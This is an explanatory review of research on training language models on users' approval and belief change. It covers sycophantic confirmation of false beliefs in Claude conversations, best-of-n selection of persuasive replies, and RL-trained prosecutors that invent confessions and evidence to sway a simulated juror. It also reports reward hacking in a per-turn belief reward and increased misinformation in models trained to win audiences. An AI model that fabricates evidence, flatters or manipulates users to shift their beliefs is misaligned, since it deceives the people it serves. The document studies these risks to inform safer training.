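The GPT-4o episode might have been one company's mistake in balancing its rewards. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general pattern in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They used automated classifiers to find signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of possible belief distortion occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In such conversations, the assistant rarely made things up and more often enthusiastically confirmed what the user already suspected, such as being the target of a conspiracy.

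The researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

A smaller group of conversations contained evidence that harm had occurred. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's judgement or sent messages it had written for them, and many of these users expressed regret. But ratings were above average when users had adopted a false belief, probably because they didn't know they had been misled.

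These are correlations, and users choose which conversations to rate. A rating also covers the whole conversation, so it cannot show that the user would have preferred the misleading reply to an honest one. But *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a small study, supports the idea that users often miss this sort of influence. In the study, 34 people saw pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. They readily noticed things like intrusive questions or an obvious sales pitch, but often overlooked flattery or took it for ordinary politeness. Some preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or convenient.

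A reward model trained on broader criteria does somewhat better than raw user ratings. Sharma and colleagues used Claude to generate 360 prompts designed to elicit the problem behaviours, and sampled up to 32 replies to each. They then applied best-of-n selection with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Stronger selection did not raise the rate of problem replies much, as the user ratings might have suggested it would, but it did not lower the rate much either.

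AI laboratories have published little about which user signals they train on now. Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that human feedback was still central, alongside artificial data generated from written descriptions of how the assistant should behave. In 2025, OpenAI listed correctness, safety and whether users like a reply among the things it tries to reward. Neither source gives how heavily each signal is weighted or describes a reward based on what users come to believe.

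### A prediction that led to fewer adverts

Predicting effects on people has also led a company to restrain itself. Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether showing people poor adverts taught them to ignore adverts in general. An ordinary experiment would not reveal this, because a group that sees more adverts behaves differently for that reason alone. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google instead showed two groups different adverts for several months, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier.

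The team then built models to predict these long-term changes from short experiments. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the main influences were the relevance of the adverts and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google changed its advertising auction in 2011 to account for long-term effects, and cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The company says both users and the business benefited.

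Platforms have seen similar reversals in other tests. Cunningham and colleagues describe one in which YouTube recommended fewer "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the comparison group's. Facebook ran the opposite experiment, removing some quality controls for a group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

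In these cases, the company had a financial reason to act on the prediction, because people reacted to poor quality by clicking less or staying away. That reason disappears when the harm is a false belief that the user is happy with. The users in Sharma and colleagues' study who had adopted false beliefs gave the assistant good ratings, so a longer experiment might have found that they came back more often. The Google models also predicted changes in whole populations, and each data point took about three months to collect. A developer using this method could learn that an assistant's style was gradually putting users off, but would not be warned about a particular reply to a particular person.

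### How far the comparison with belief goes

All of these systems predicted behaviour or approval rather than beliefs, so they are only partial analogies for training on belief forecasts.

Past training on engagement and approval is a close guide to how accurate a forecaster has to be. Platforms use predictions of users' survey answers with a correlation of about 0.2, and Chai's small reward models changed how long people stayed. The best forecaster in the PUPPET study reached a correlation of 0.46 for belief change, though this was not measured on choosing between drafts. Errors that make a forecast useless for protecting one user can average out over millions of conversations, so inaccuracy is poor protection against someone who uses the forecast as a training target.

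If a few users are unusually easy to persuade and the assistant can recognise them, rewarding it for shifting beliefs would probably also encourage it to treat those users differently, as rewarding it for approval did in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

Engagement data is far more plentiful than data on beliefs. Clicks and replies accumulate as people use a product, and Chai could draw on 50 million partial conversations. But a company has to ask people what they believe, which is why PUPPET has only about a thousand participants. A developer who wants more data may use simulated listeners, but their reactions can differ from people's in ways that training would exploit.

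An assistant trained on approval tends to agree with users, since people like having their views confirmed. An assistant trained on belief shift gets little reward for agreeing with someone who is already certain, and more for changing their mind. Users who dislike being pushed can give a thumbs-down, which restrains an assistant trained on approval but not one trained on belief shift alone.

For the same reason, the small effects of feeds on political attitudes offer limited reassurance. A feed chooses among posts that other people wrote, and its effects on attitudes are a by-product of optimizing for engagement. An assistant rewarded for changing users' beliefs would write each message to change one reader's mind about a particular statement.

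A belief forecast contains information that a prediction of engagement or approval lacks. A model that predicts approval would score as successes the conversations in which Claude users adopted false beliefs. A forecaster that predicted how confident users would become in them could flag the same conversations, if its predictions were compared with a suitable reference belief.

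## Choosing the replies predicted to change minds most

In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) pointed out that an AI system could write many candidate replies and send the most persuasive one. They compared this to having a team of speechwriters and picking the speech most likely to influence the audience. Chai's app already worked much like this, but selected replies for engagement. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues instead selected replies by how far they were predicted to move people's opinions, and tested this on real people.

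The study consisted of three experiments in Britain with 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. Each participant rated a political stance from 0 to 100, such as whether the country should reach net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They then chatted with a language model for two to ten turns and rated the stance again. The model was instructed to win support for the stance without revealing that aim. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

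The ratings measure support for policies rather than belief in facts. The evidence does not establish a correct level of support for net zero, so the study cannot show whether a shift took someone closer to the truth. However, the researchers did check whether what the models told people was true.

### A forecaster trained on 56,283 conversations

The training data were 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, with the participants' ratings before and after each one. The researchers cut each conversation off after the first turn, the second turn and so on, and trained GPT-4o to predict from each partial version how persuasive the whole conversation would be. GPT-4o also learned to predict the participant's next message, whether they would give the latest message a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks helped stop it from memorising quirks of the training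 data. It used only the persuasion prediction to choose replies.

In the next two experiments, the forecaster chose the replies in some conversations and not in others. It used best-of-n selection after each message from the participant, with 12 drafts in the second experiment and 20 in the third. It therefore had to make each forecast before seeing how the participant responded to the draft. Hackenburg and colleagues judged the forecaster by whether selection made conversations more persuasive, rather than by comparing each forecast with the shift that followed.

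### Why a correct ranking is enough

Selection depends only on how the drafts rank, so an error that affects every draft's prediction equally doesn't change which one is chosen. The forecaster's estimate of how stubborn the reader is can therefore be far off and still lead to a good choice.

Even the ranking can be fairly poor. As a simplification, suppose that the real effects of the possible drafts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ points, that the forecasts follow one too, and that the two have a correlation of ρ. The draft with the highest of 12 forecasts then beats a randomly chosen draft by an average of:

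1.63 × ρ × σ

The multiplier of 1.63 is the number of standard deviations by which the largest of 12 random draws typically exceeds the average. If σ is 2 points and ρ is 0.3, selection adds about 1 point per reply, compared with 3.3 points for a perfect forecaster. Going from 12 drafts to 20 raises the multiplier only from 1.63 to 1.87. When the drafts are similar, σ is small and even an excellent forecaster adds little.

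### Larger gains for weaker models

The researchers tested selection on two open models, which anyone can download and retrain. They also fine-tuned the models to imitate conversations that had persuaded people. The table gives each version's persuasive effect in points.

| Model | No persuasion training | Replies chosen by forecaster | Fine-tuned on persuasive dialogues | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
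| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 9.9 |

Across the two models, selection added 2.32 points. In the same study, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of 1.59 points.

Selection made the small model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. However, the forecaster that chose the small model's replies was a version of GPT-4o, so the experiment does not show that the small model could be this persuasive without help from a large one. Chai's reward models were tiny and still worked, which suggests that a much smaller forecaster might be enough.

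Selection did much less for frontier models (the most capable ones), which their developers had already trained extensively. It made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, which leaves the forecaster less to choose between. They also think a different set-up could achieve more, because in this one each conversation used one randomly assigned strategy, such as storytelling or citing evidence, and the forecaster could choose only among drafts that followed it.

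Fine-tuning on about 9,000 persuasive dialogues added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had picked dialogues in which people's views shifted more than their background and starting views would predict. Many of those people may have been easier to persuade than these characteristics suggested, in which case the messages were not unusually persuasive and copying them would achieve little. The forecaster had an advantage because it also learned from unsuccessful conversations.

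Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. In one version, the forecaster received the participant's age, education, politics and reasons for their initial view. The small gain fits the PUPPET results, in which personal profiles barely improved most models' forecasts. The effect on a few people could still have been larger than this average.

### Why accuracy fell

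Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

Selecting the replies predicted to be most persuasive reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points in the Llama models, whereas fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues raised it by 4.89 points. The fine-tuned models may have become more accurate by imitating GPT-4o, which took part in many of those dialogues. In the first experiment, 85% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 74% for the larger Llama model. In frontier models, selection had no significant effect on accuracy, even in the third experiment, where it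 increased persuasion.

The researchers attribute the loss to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Of the eight strategies they tried, supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But when a model makes more factual claims, a larger share of them seem to be inaccurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use evidence, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The forecaster's score did not penalise false claims, so if the forecaster favoured drafts with more claims, it would have let more errors through.

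On this account, the errors are a by-product, and lying does not itself persuade. To test this, the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but the model became no more persuasive. This is a weak test because the instruction changed accuracy so little. Most policies also have some real evidence in their favour, so lies may matter more on other topics. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o was much better at promoting conspiracy theories when it did not have to be accurate, probably because few true facts support them.

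The evidence for the role of information density is partly correlational. The researchers assigned strategies and selection at random, so they can say these caused the changes in persuasion and accuracy. But they did not vary the number of claims by itself, and an instruction to use evidence also changes a message's length, structure and tone. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation in the Llama models, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained, so the forecaster was probably choosing drafts for other qualities as well.

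Combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training method increased both persuasion and inaccuracy. In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

### How far selection can move a model

Best-of-n selection can only send replies that the model has drafted, which limits how much it can change the model's behaviour. To calculate the limit, let u be the probability that a random draft scores lower than a given reply. Selecting the best of n drafts multiplies the probability of that reply by n × u^(n−1). With 12 drafts, a reply at the top of the ranking (u = 1) becomes 12 times as likely, while one in the middle (u = 0.5) becomes about 170 times less likely.

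The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the replies that selection sends:

∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) log(n u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n−1)/n

For 12 drafts, this is 2.48 − 0.92, or about 1.57 nats (a nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms). This means a reply sent after selection is typically about 4.8 times as likely as it was before. For 20 drafts, it is 2.05 nats. The formula is exact if drafts never tie and an upper bound if they can. For example, if all the drafts are identical, selection changes nothing and the true divergence is zero.

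A behaviour that is very rare in the original model therefore stays rare. A reply the model would write once in a million times can appear at most 12 times in a million. But selection can make a fairly common fault appear in most replies. Suppose a tenth of the drafts contain a misleading statistic and the forecaster always prefers those drafts. The chance that at least one of 12 drafts contains one is 1 − 0.9¹², so about 72% of the replies users receive will have a misleading statistic.

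The limit also applies to each reply separately, so it adds up over a conversation. The conversations in the study lasted seven turns on average, which raises the limit to about 11 nats. Reinforcement learning has no fixed limit of this kind.

### Comparison with expert human persuaders

Frontier models are strong persuaders even without a forecaster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The models were instructed to persuade people with information. The study came from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and first appeared in June 2026.

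The humans competed for cash, with top prizes of £1,000 for every group except the ordinary laypeople. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy questions and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
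| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was not statistically significant. These leads are several times larger than the 0.63 points that selection added to frontier models in the earlier study.

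The AI wrote 294 words per reply and responded almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This is stronger evidence for the information-density account than the comparison of strategies is, because the researchers directly restricted how much the AI could write. But the restriction also made the replies shorter and slower, so the drop in claims may not be the only reason the lead disappeared.

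The people being persuaded were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only weakly (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. A developer would therefore learn little from users' complaints if its forecaster began to favour false claims.

The AI's advantage extended to a small real decision. The researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by about 21 pence.

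Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, but that follow-up took place before the selection experiments. It is unknown how long the extra shift from selection lasts. All the participants in both studies were also paid, and people may be less willing to spend ten minutes discussing policy with a chatbot in ordinary life.

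## Reinforcement learning on the beliefs of simulated listeners

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour more than best-of-n selection can, but it requires a listener's reaction to every attempt, and one training run can involve thousands of conversations. Researchers therefore usually simulate the listener with a language model and use the change in belief it reports as the reward.

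### A prosecutor rewarded for the juror's belief

Wei and colleagues took their court cases from a dataset that Cheng and colleagues built from the Old Bailey's records. Each case has a short summary of the charge and a list of separate items of evidence, such as a constable's statement that he found missing clothes under a bed. The prosecutor model received the whole list, while the juror model received only the summary and what the prosecutor wrote. The list makes invented evidence easy to identify, because a confession that isn't on it must be made up.

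The main prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the juror was a larger Qwen model. The prosecutor spoke three times. After each speech, the juror replied and gave its probability of guilt from 0 to 1. The reward was:

reward = (final belief − initial belief) + 0.1 × format score

The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each case several times and makes the attempts that score above the average for that case more likely. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 cases and kept another 100 for testing.

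Some jurors were neutral and started with a belief in guilt of 0.5. Stubborn jurors started at 0.1 and were instructed to demand overwhelming, corroborated evidence. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised the stubborn jurors' belief by 0.49 on average and the 8-billion-parameter one by 0.37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by an average of 0.86 out of a possible 0.9, leaving these jurors about 96% sure of guilt.

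Training raised the number of claims the prosecutors invented against the stubborn juror from about one per game to more than six. Nearly every game against this juror then contained false information, compared with 73% of games for a 4-billion-parameter prosecutor trained against the neutral juror. The models also distorted real evidence more often and told the juror what probability of guilt to hold. A 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

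In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first speech, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 because there was still no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In the next speech, the prosecutor presented a confession in one defendant's handwriting and surveillance video from a pub. The video had to be an invention, since the Old Bailey records end in 1913, before surveillance video existed. In a forgery case, the juror had already reached 0.92 when the prosecutor invented a forensic examiner, bank records and a recorded confession, because even a small further increase earned reward.

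The juror's replies in effect showed the prosecutor what to invent. This may be why the prosecutor fabricated more for the stubborn juror, since real evidence was less likely to satisfy it.

Lying was also unusually safe in this experiment because the juror had no evidence list to check and was told that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that whatever it revealed was true. The Qwen model that played the juror also counted the fabrications, but it was given the list for that task, so it could identify inventions it had accepted as the juror.

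Wei and colleagues asked doctoral students to review the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, and the students agreed with 95% of them. However, those games came from untrained models and models trained with a penalty for misconduct. None came from the models trained on belief shift alone, which produced the main result.

### Which tactics went with larger shifts

The auditor looked for 42 persuasion tactics, of which the researchers classed 11 as misaligned. These either distort the facts, for example with invented evidence or rumours, or coerce the listener, for example with threats or a false account of the burden of proof. The tactics classed as acceptable include time pressure, appeals to guilt and fear, and small cues that work without the listener noticing. Many people would call some of these manipulative, so the count of misaligned tactics probably leaves out some manipulation.

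To find out which tactics the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games in which untrained and differently instructed prosecutors faced the stubborn juror. A plain correlation between a tactic and the juror's final belief would be misleading, because some cases are easy to win whatever the prosecutor does. The researchers therefore removed the typical result for each case, and for each combination of model and prompt, before calculating it:

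adjusted correlation = Corr(tactic use − expected use, final belief − expected belief)

If games with a given case and prompt typically ended with a belief of 0.7, and one with distorted evidence ended at 0.8, only the extra 0.1 would count in favour of the distortion.

The tactics that training increased most were distorting evidence, inventing evidence and telling the juror what to believe. These also had some of the highest correlations with the juror's final belief, but logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point for the listener to judge by) had positive correlations too. Even after the adjustment, the correlations do not show that any tactic changed the juror's belief, because a speech with an invented witness may also be more specific or better organised than one without.

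In conversations unrelated to trials, both prosecutor models also invented substantially more after courtroom training than before it, and the larger model's count of inventions more than doubled. The researchers tested the models as a seller persuading someone to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a patient with low energy. The nutrition test was small, with 28 games built from the same five claims.

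### Whether the models recognised their own inventions

A model that invents evidence might still be able to tell that it is false, or it might have lost track of what is in the record. To find out which, Wei and colleagues collected invented claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked models from each stage whether the claims were true. Sometimes they asked the question on its own, with the evidence list, and sometimes in the middle of the trial, as a judge's question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully.

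Claims invented later in training were easier to recognise as false. But when tested on a fixed set of invented claims, models from later in training accepted more of them as true. All the models made more mistakes in the middle of a trial than when asked separately.

The researchers concluded that some of the fabrication was error and some was deception. But every claim in this test was false, so a model that had simply become more likely to answer "true" would have produced the same pattern. Either way, a developer could not reliably find the fabrications by asking the model about them.

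### Rewarding belief change after every turn

A reward based on the listener's final belief does not show which message changed it. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by measuring the listener's state after every turn. The paper's method, PROBE-RPO, was used to train Qwen3-4B to persuade a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in everyday disputes. In one of them, a hospital's chief medical officer has to convince a senior doctor to give up a sepsis protocol he helped develop. The listener has a hidden reason to resist and can accept, accept on one condition, reject or remain undecided.

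After each of the listener's replies, the training program copies the conversation and puts three yes/no questions to the copy. They ask whether the persuader understands the listener's worries, whether it is persuasive, and whether the listener has become more open to the proposal. The program doesn't wait for a written answer. It reads the probabilities that the listener model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word, then discards the copy, so the questions never enter the conversation. The reward for a turn comes from three steps:

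s = P(yes) − P(no), for each question

B = the average of the three values of s

turn reward = (B after the turn − B before it) / 2

In one test conversation, a laboratory manager tried to get a senior scientist to repeat an experiment before publishing it. After two turns, the three values were −0.98, −1.00 and −0.96, so B was −0.98. The manager then offered a concrete 30-day plan with no forms or committees. The values became 0.99, −0.64 and 1.00, which raised B to 0.45 and gave the turn a reward of about 0.72.

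When the turn rewards are added up, everything between the first and last measurement cancels out. The total is half the difference between the final and initial B, so the persuader cannot earn more by prolonging the conversation. Liu and colleagues combined this total with a reward for the outcome:

total reward = outcome reward + λ × sum of turn rewards

The outcome reward was 3 for acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A judge model could add or subtract up to 2 points for the persuader's strategy. The weight λ determines how much the belief change counts. The table shows results from 120 test conversations for each version.

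| Training | Accepted | Accepted on condition | Undecided | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Outcome reward only (λ = 0) | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Outcome and belief reward (λ = 0.5) | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| Heavier belief reward (λ = 1) | 30.0% | 34.2% | 28.3% | 7.5% |
| Belief reward only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |

A moderate belief reward seems to have helped partly by giving the model more to learn from. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, and when all four attempts end with no decision, the outcome reward cannot rank them. In training without the belief reward, 21% of groups were tied in this way. With it, most tied groups still contained small differences in belief that the algorithm could use. Each value of λ had only one training run, so some of the difference in results may be luck.

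With λ at 1, the persuader moved the listener's B just as far, to an average of 0.67, but won full acceptance in only 30% of conversations. A listener that agrees on one condition has shifted its belief nearly as far as one that agrees outright, so both produce almost the same belief reward. Open questions about the listener's concerns earned the most belief reward, while spelling out who would do what by when was the best way to win acceptance but earned the least belief reward. A developer choosing the version with the highest acceptance rate during training would have picked the one with λ at 1, which did worst in the test.

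This is a mild case of reward hacking, in which the measured belief rises without the agreement the developer wanted. The measure also doesn't directly measure belief in a statement, because two of the three questions are about the listener's opinion of the persuader and none is about whether anything is true.

Liu and colleagues reported no measure of honesty. They counted how often messages cited figures or precedents, but not how many of these were real. The judge model assessed whether the persuader asked about the listener's concerns and adapted to resistance, and its instructions did not mention accuracy. A "yes" to any of the three yes/no questions favoured the persuader. The researchers describe how to add a question that would penalise the persuader if the listener felt pressured, but they did not use one in these experiments.

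The results cannot show whether the additional agreements rested on true claims, although the trained model's style looks respectable. About 80% of its opening messages contained an open question, and later ones offered practical plans. But the persuader's instructions already recommended asking about concerns first, and the model could invent plans as easily as confessions.

### Giving the persuader a forecast

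A forecast can also help a persuader decide what to say. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained a small classifier to read a conversation and predict how strongly the listener agreed with each likely objection. They put these predictions in the persuader's prompt and trained the persuader with reinforcement learning, using the simulated listener's change in attitude as the main reward.

The persuaders had only 3 billion parameters. A Llama model moved listeners by an average of 12.4 percentage points before training, 21.8 after reinforcement learning alone, and 24.4 after reinforcement learning with the predictions. For a Qwen model, the figures were 11.8, 14.6 and 17.5. GPT-4o moved listeners by 12.5 points with no special training. The version with predictions also had the persuader list possible objections beforehand, which may account for part of the improvement.

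### Competing for customers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over a simulated audience with sales pitches based on product descriptions, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. The audience was GPT-4o-mini playing 20 characters, who chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like. The training rewarded these choices rather than beliefs, so the experiment is closely related to training on belief shift but doesn't test it directly.

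The method was also simpler than full reinforcement learning. A model wrote two versions of each text, the characters voted, and the model learned to imitate the winner. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each character thought of the two texts, which trains it both to anticipate its audience and to please it.

The models had instructions to stay true to the source material. GPT-4o then checked 1,024 texts of each kind for problems. The table gives the share of texts with each problem, and the last column gives the relative change from the untrained model to the text-feedback version.

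| Problem | Model | Untrained | Imitating winners | Text feedback | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | Qwen3-8B | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Campaign disinformation | Qwen3-8B | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Populist campaign language | Qwen3-8B | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | +11.9% |
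| | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen3-8B | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen3-8B | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | +16.3% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% | +39.8% |

The percentage increases make rare problems look dramatic. Qwen's 188.6% increase in social media disinformation is a rise from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. Its 39.6% increase in misleading sales claims is about four extra pitches.

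"Disinformation" has a narrow meaning here too. GPT-4o flagged any number or statistic that wasn't in the source, so a correct figure from elsewhere would count as disinformation. In a typical example, a trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78.

On the same measure, Llama's disinformation fell. With text feedback, the two models started far apart and ended at similar rates, 4.79% and 5.53%. Training may have moved both towards the amount of numerical detail the simulated readers liked, by leading one model to add figures and the other to remove them.

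El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With the original audience, the rate of misconduct rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its untrained version. With the new one, it rose in 13 and fell in 7. Misleading sales claims and populist language increased throughout, but encouragement of unsafe acts mostly declined. The amount of misconduct after such training therefore seems to depend on which listeners the model trained with.

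Trained models made modest gains, winning between 50.1% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions in front of the original audience. Learning to predict the audience's thoughts was only slightly more successful on average than imitating winners. Qwen's sales pitches barely improved under either method, so better sales performance cannot explain the small rise in its misleading claims.

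### Why a reward for persuasion lets dishonesty grow

In all these experiments, a true argument and a false one earned the same persuasion reward if they had the same effect on the listener. Equal rewards alone would not make a model less honest, but dishonesty grows when it persuades slightly better than honesty, because nothing in the reward offsets that advantage.

A simplified calculation shows how small the advantage can be. Suppose a model can argue a case either honestly or with invented evidence. If training continues to its ideal end point, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, then:

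new odds of inventing evidence = old odds × e^(d/c)

Here d is the extra reward for inventing evidence, and c is the strength of the penalty. If d is zero, the odds of inventing evidence stay the same. Suppose c is 0.05 and the model starts by inventing evidence in 10% of its speeches. If doing so raises the juror's belief by an extra 0.1, the rate ends at 45%. If it raises the belief by an extra 0.2, the rate ends at 86%. Real training usually stops well short of these rates, and it may never discover some tactics, but it still pushes the model in the same direction.

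Inventing evidence had an advantage in the courtroom because the true evidence was fixed and sometimes weak. An invented confession could answer the juror's exact objection, and the juror could not check it. El and Zou's simulated readers could not check what they read either, because they saw only the finished texts and not the product descriptions or articles behind them. If a listener could catch lies and penalised them, d would be negative.

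Instructions alone did not keep the models honest. Wei and colleagues told their prosecutors to be honest about what they presented, and El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to their sources. In Costello and colleagues' experiments with conspiracy theories, an instruction to be accurate did restrain GPT-4o, but no training was pushing that model towards dishonesty. Wei and colleagues had more success when they subtracted reward for each dishonest tactic, though this made the prosecutors somewhat less persuasive.

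### How much small models persuading other models reveals about people

These experiments may show only how small models learn to exploit other models. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested their trained persuaders on people, and simulated listeners are poor substitutes for individuals. In Chen and colleagues' test on a Reddit forum, agreement between models and people about whether a reply had changed someone's mind was between 0.08 and 0.18, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

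Training a persuader on simulated listeners would teach it to exploit some of these differences. Because the models in that test overrated signs of credibility, a persuader trained on them might invent more experts than it would need to convince people. It might also learn to avoid words such as "we" and "our", which made replies less convincing to the models but had no reliable effect on people.

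Success with new model listeners is only partly reassuring. Liu and colleagues' persuader won full acceptance in 75% of conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5, neither of which it had trained with. But models tend to agree with one another more than with people, so a tactic could work on many models and still fail on humans. Transfer between models can also fail. Han and colleagues' Qwen persuader moved Microsoft's Phi-4 by about 21 points before reinforcement learning with a different listener, but by only 16 afterward.

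A developer can reduce this problem by training with more varied listeners. Cheng and colleagues trained some persuaders only with listeners that follow the standard rule for updating probabilities, and others with several kinds of listeners, including some that cling to their initial views. Training with several kinds increased the average belief change by 2.5% to 12%, even when the target was GPT-5-mini.

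El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one from Llama before training and one from the text-feedback version. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. The statistical test treated every choice as independent, although each person made about 25 of them, so the result is less certain than it appears. It also does not show that people reward false claims, because only 2.6% of this model's pitches were misleading, which would be one or two of the 49.

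In Chen and colleagues' data, longer replies and replies with links to sources were more successful at persuading both models and people. A persuader that learned from simulated listeners to write longer messages with more sources would therefore probably gain some influence over people, and would have more chances to make errors.

Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political persuasion is a useful check on the size of the effect because its forecaster learned from real people's ratings. Choosing the replies predicted to be most persuasive made the Llama models only slightly less accurate. Selection is weaker than reinforcement learning, and people know things that the simulated juror did not. The sixfold rise in fabrication is therefore evidence that the reward permits such a rise when lies work and nobody checks them, but it is not an estimate of what would happen with human listeners.

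People can check claims, but participants in the contest between AI and expert human persuaders were poor at noticing errors. Training on real people's beliefs might therefore penalise obvious inventions, such as surveillance video in a Victorian pub, but not plausible ones. El and Zou also suggest that real users might punish fabrication, and propose testing this by training on human feedback.

The objection is weaker when the intended listener is a model. El and Zou point to online shopping, where one company's AI may write a sales pitch that a customer's AI reads before choosing what to buy. A seller preparing for that market would have good reason to train its AI on simulated customers, and any weakness found in them during training could also be present in the real customer's AI.

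## Penalising predicted harm to a user's beliefs

The algorithms that trained these persuaders can also train an assistant not to mislead people. The developer forecasts where each reply will leave the user's belief and subtracts the predicted harm from the reward:

reward = task success − λ × predicted harm

Task success could be a user's approval or a completed sale. Predicted harm is the distance between the forecast belief and a reference belief, which the developer has to choose. The weight λ sets how much task success the developer will give up for less predicted harm, from none when λ is zero to almost any amount when it is very large.

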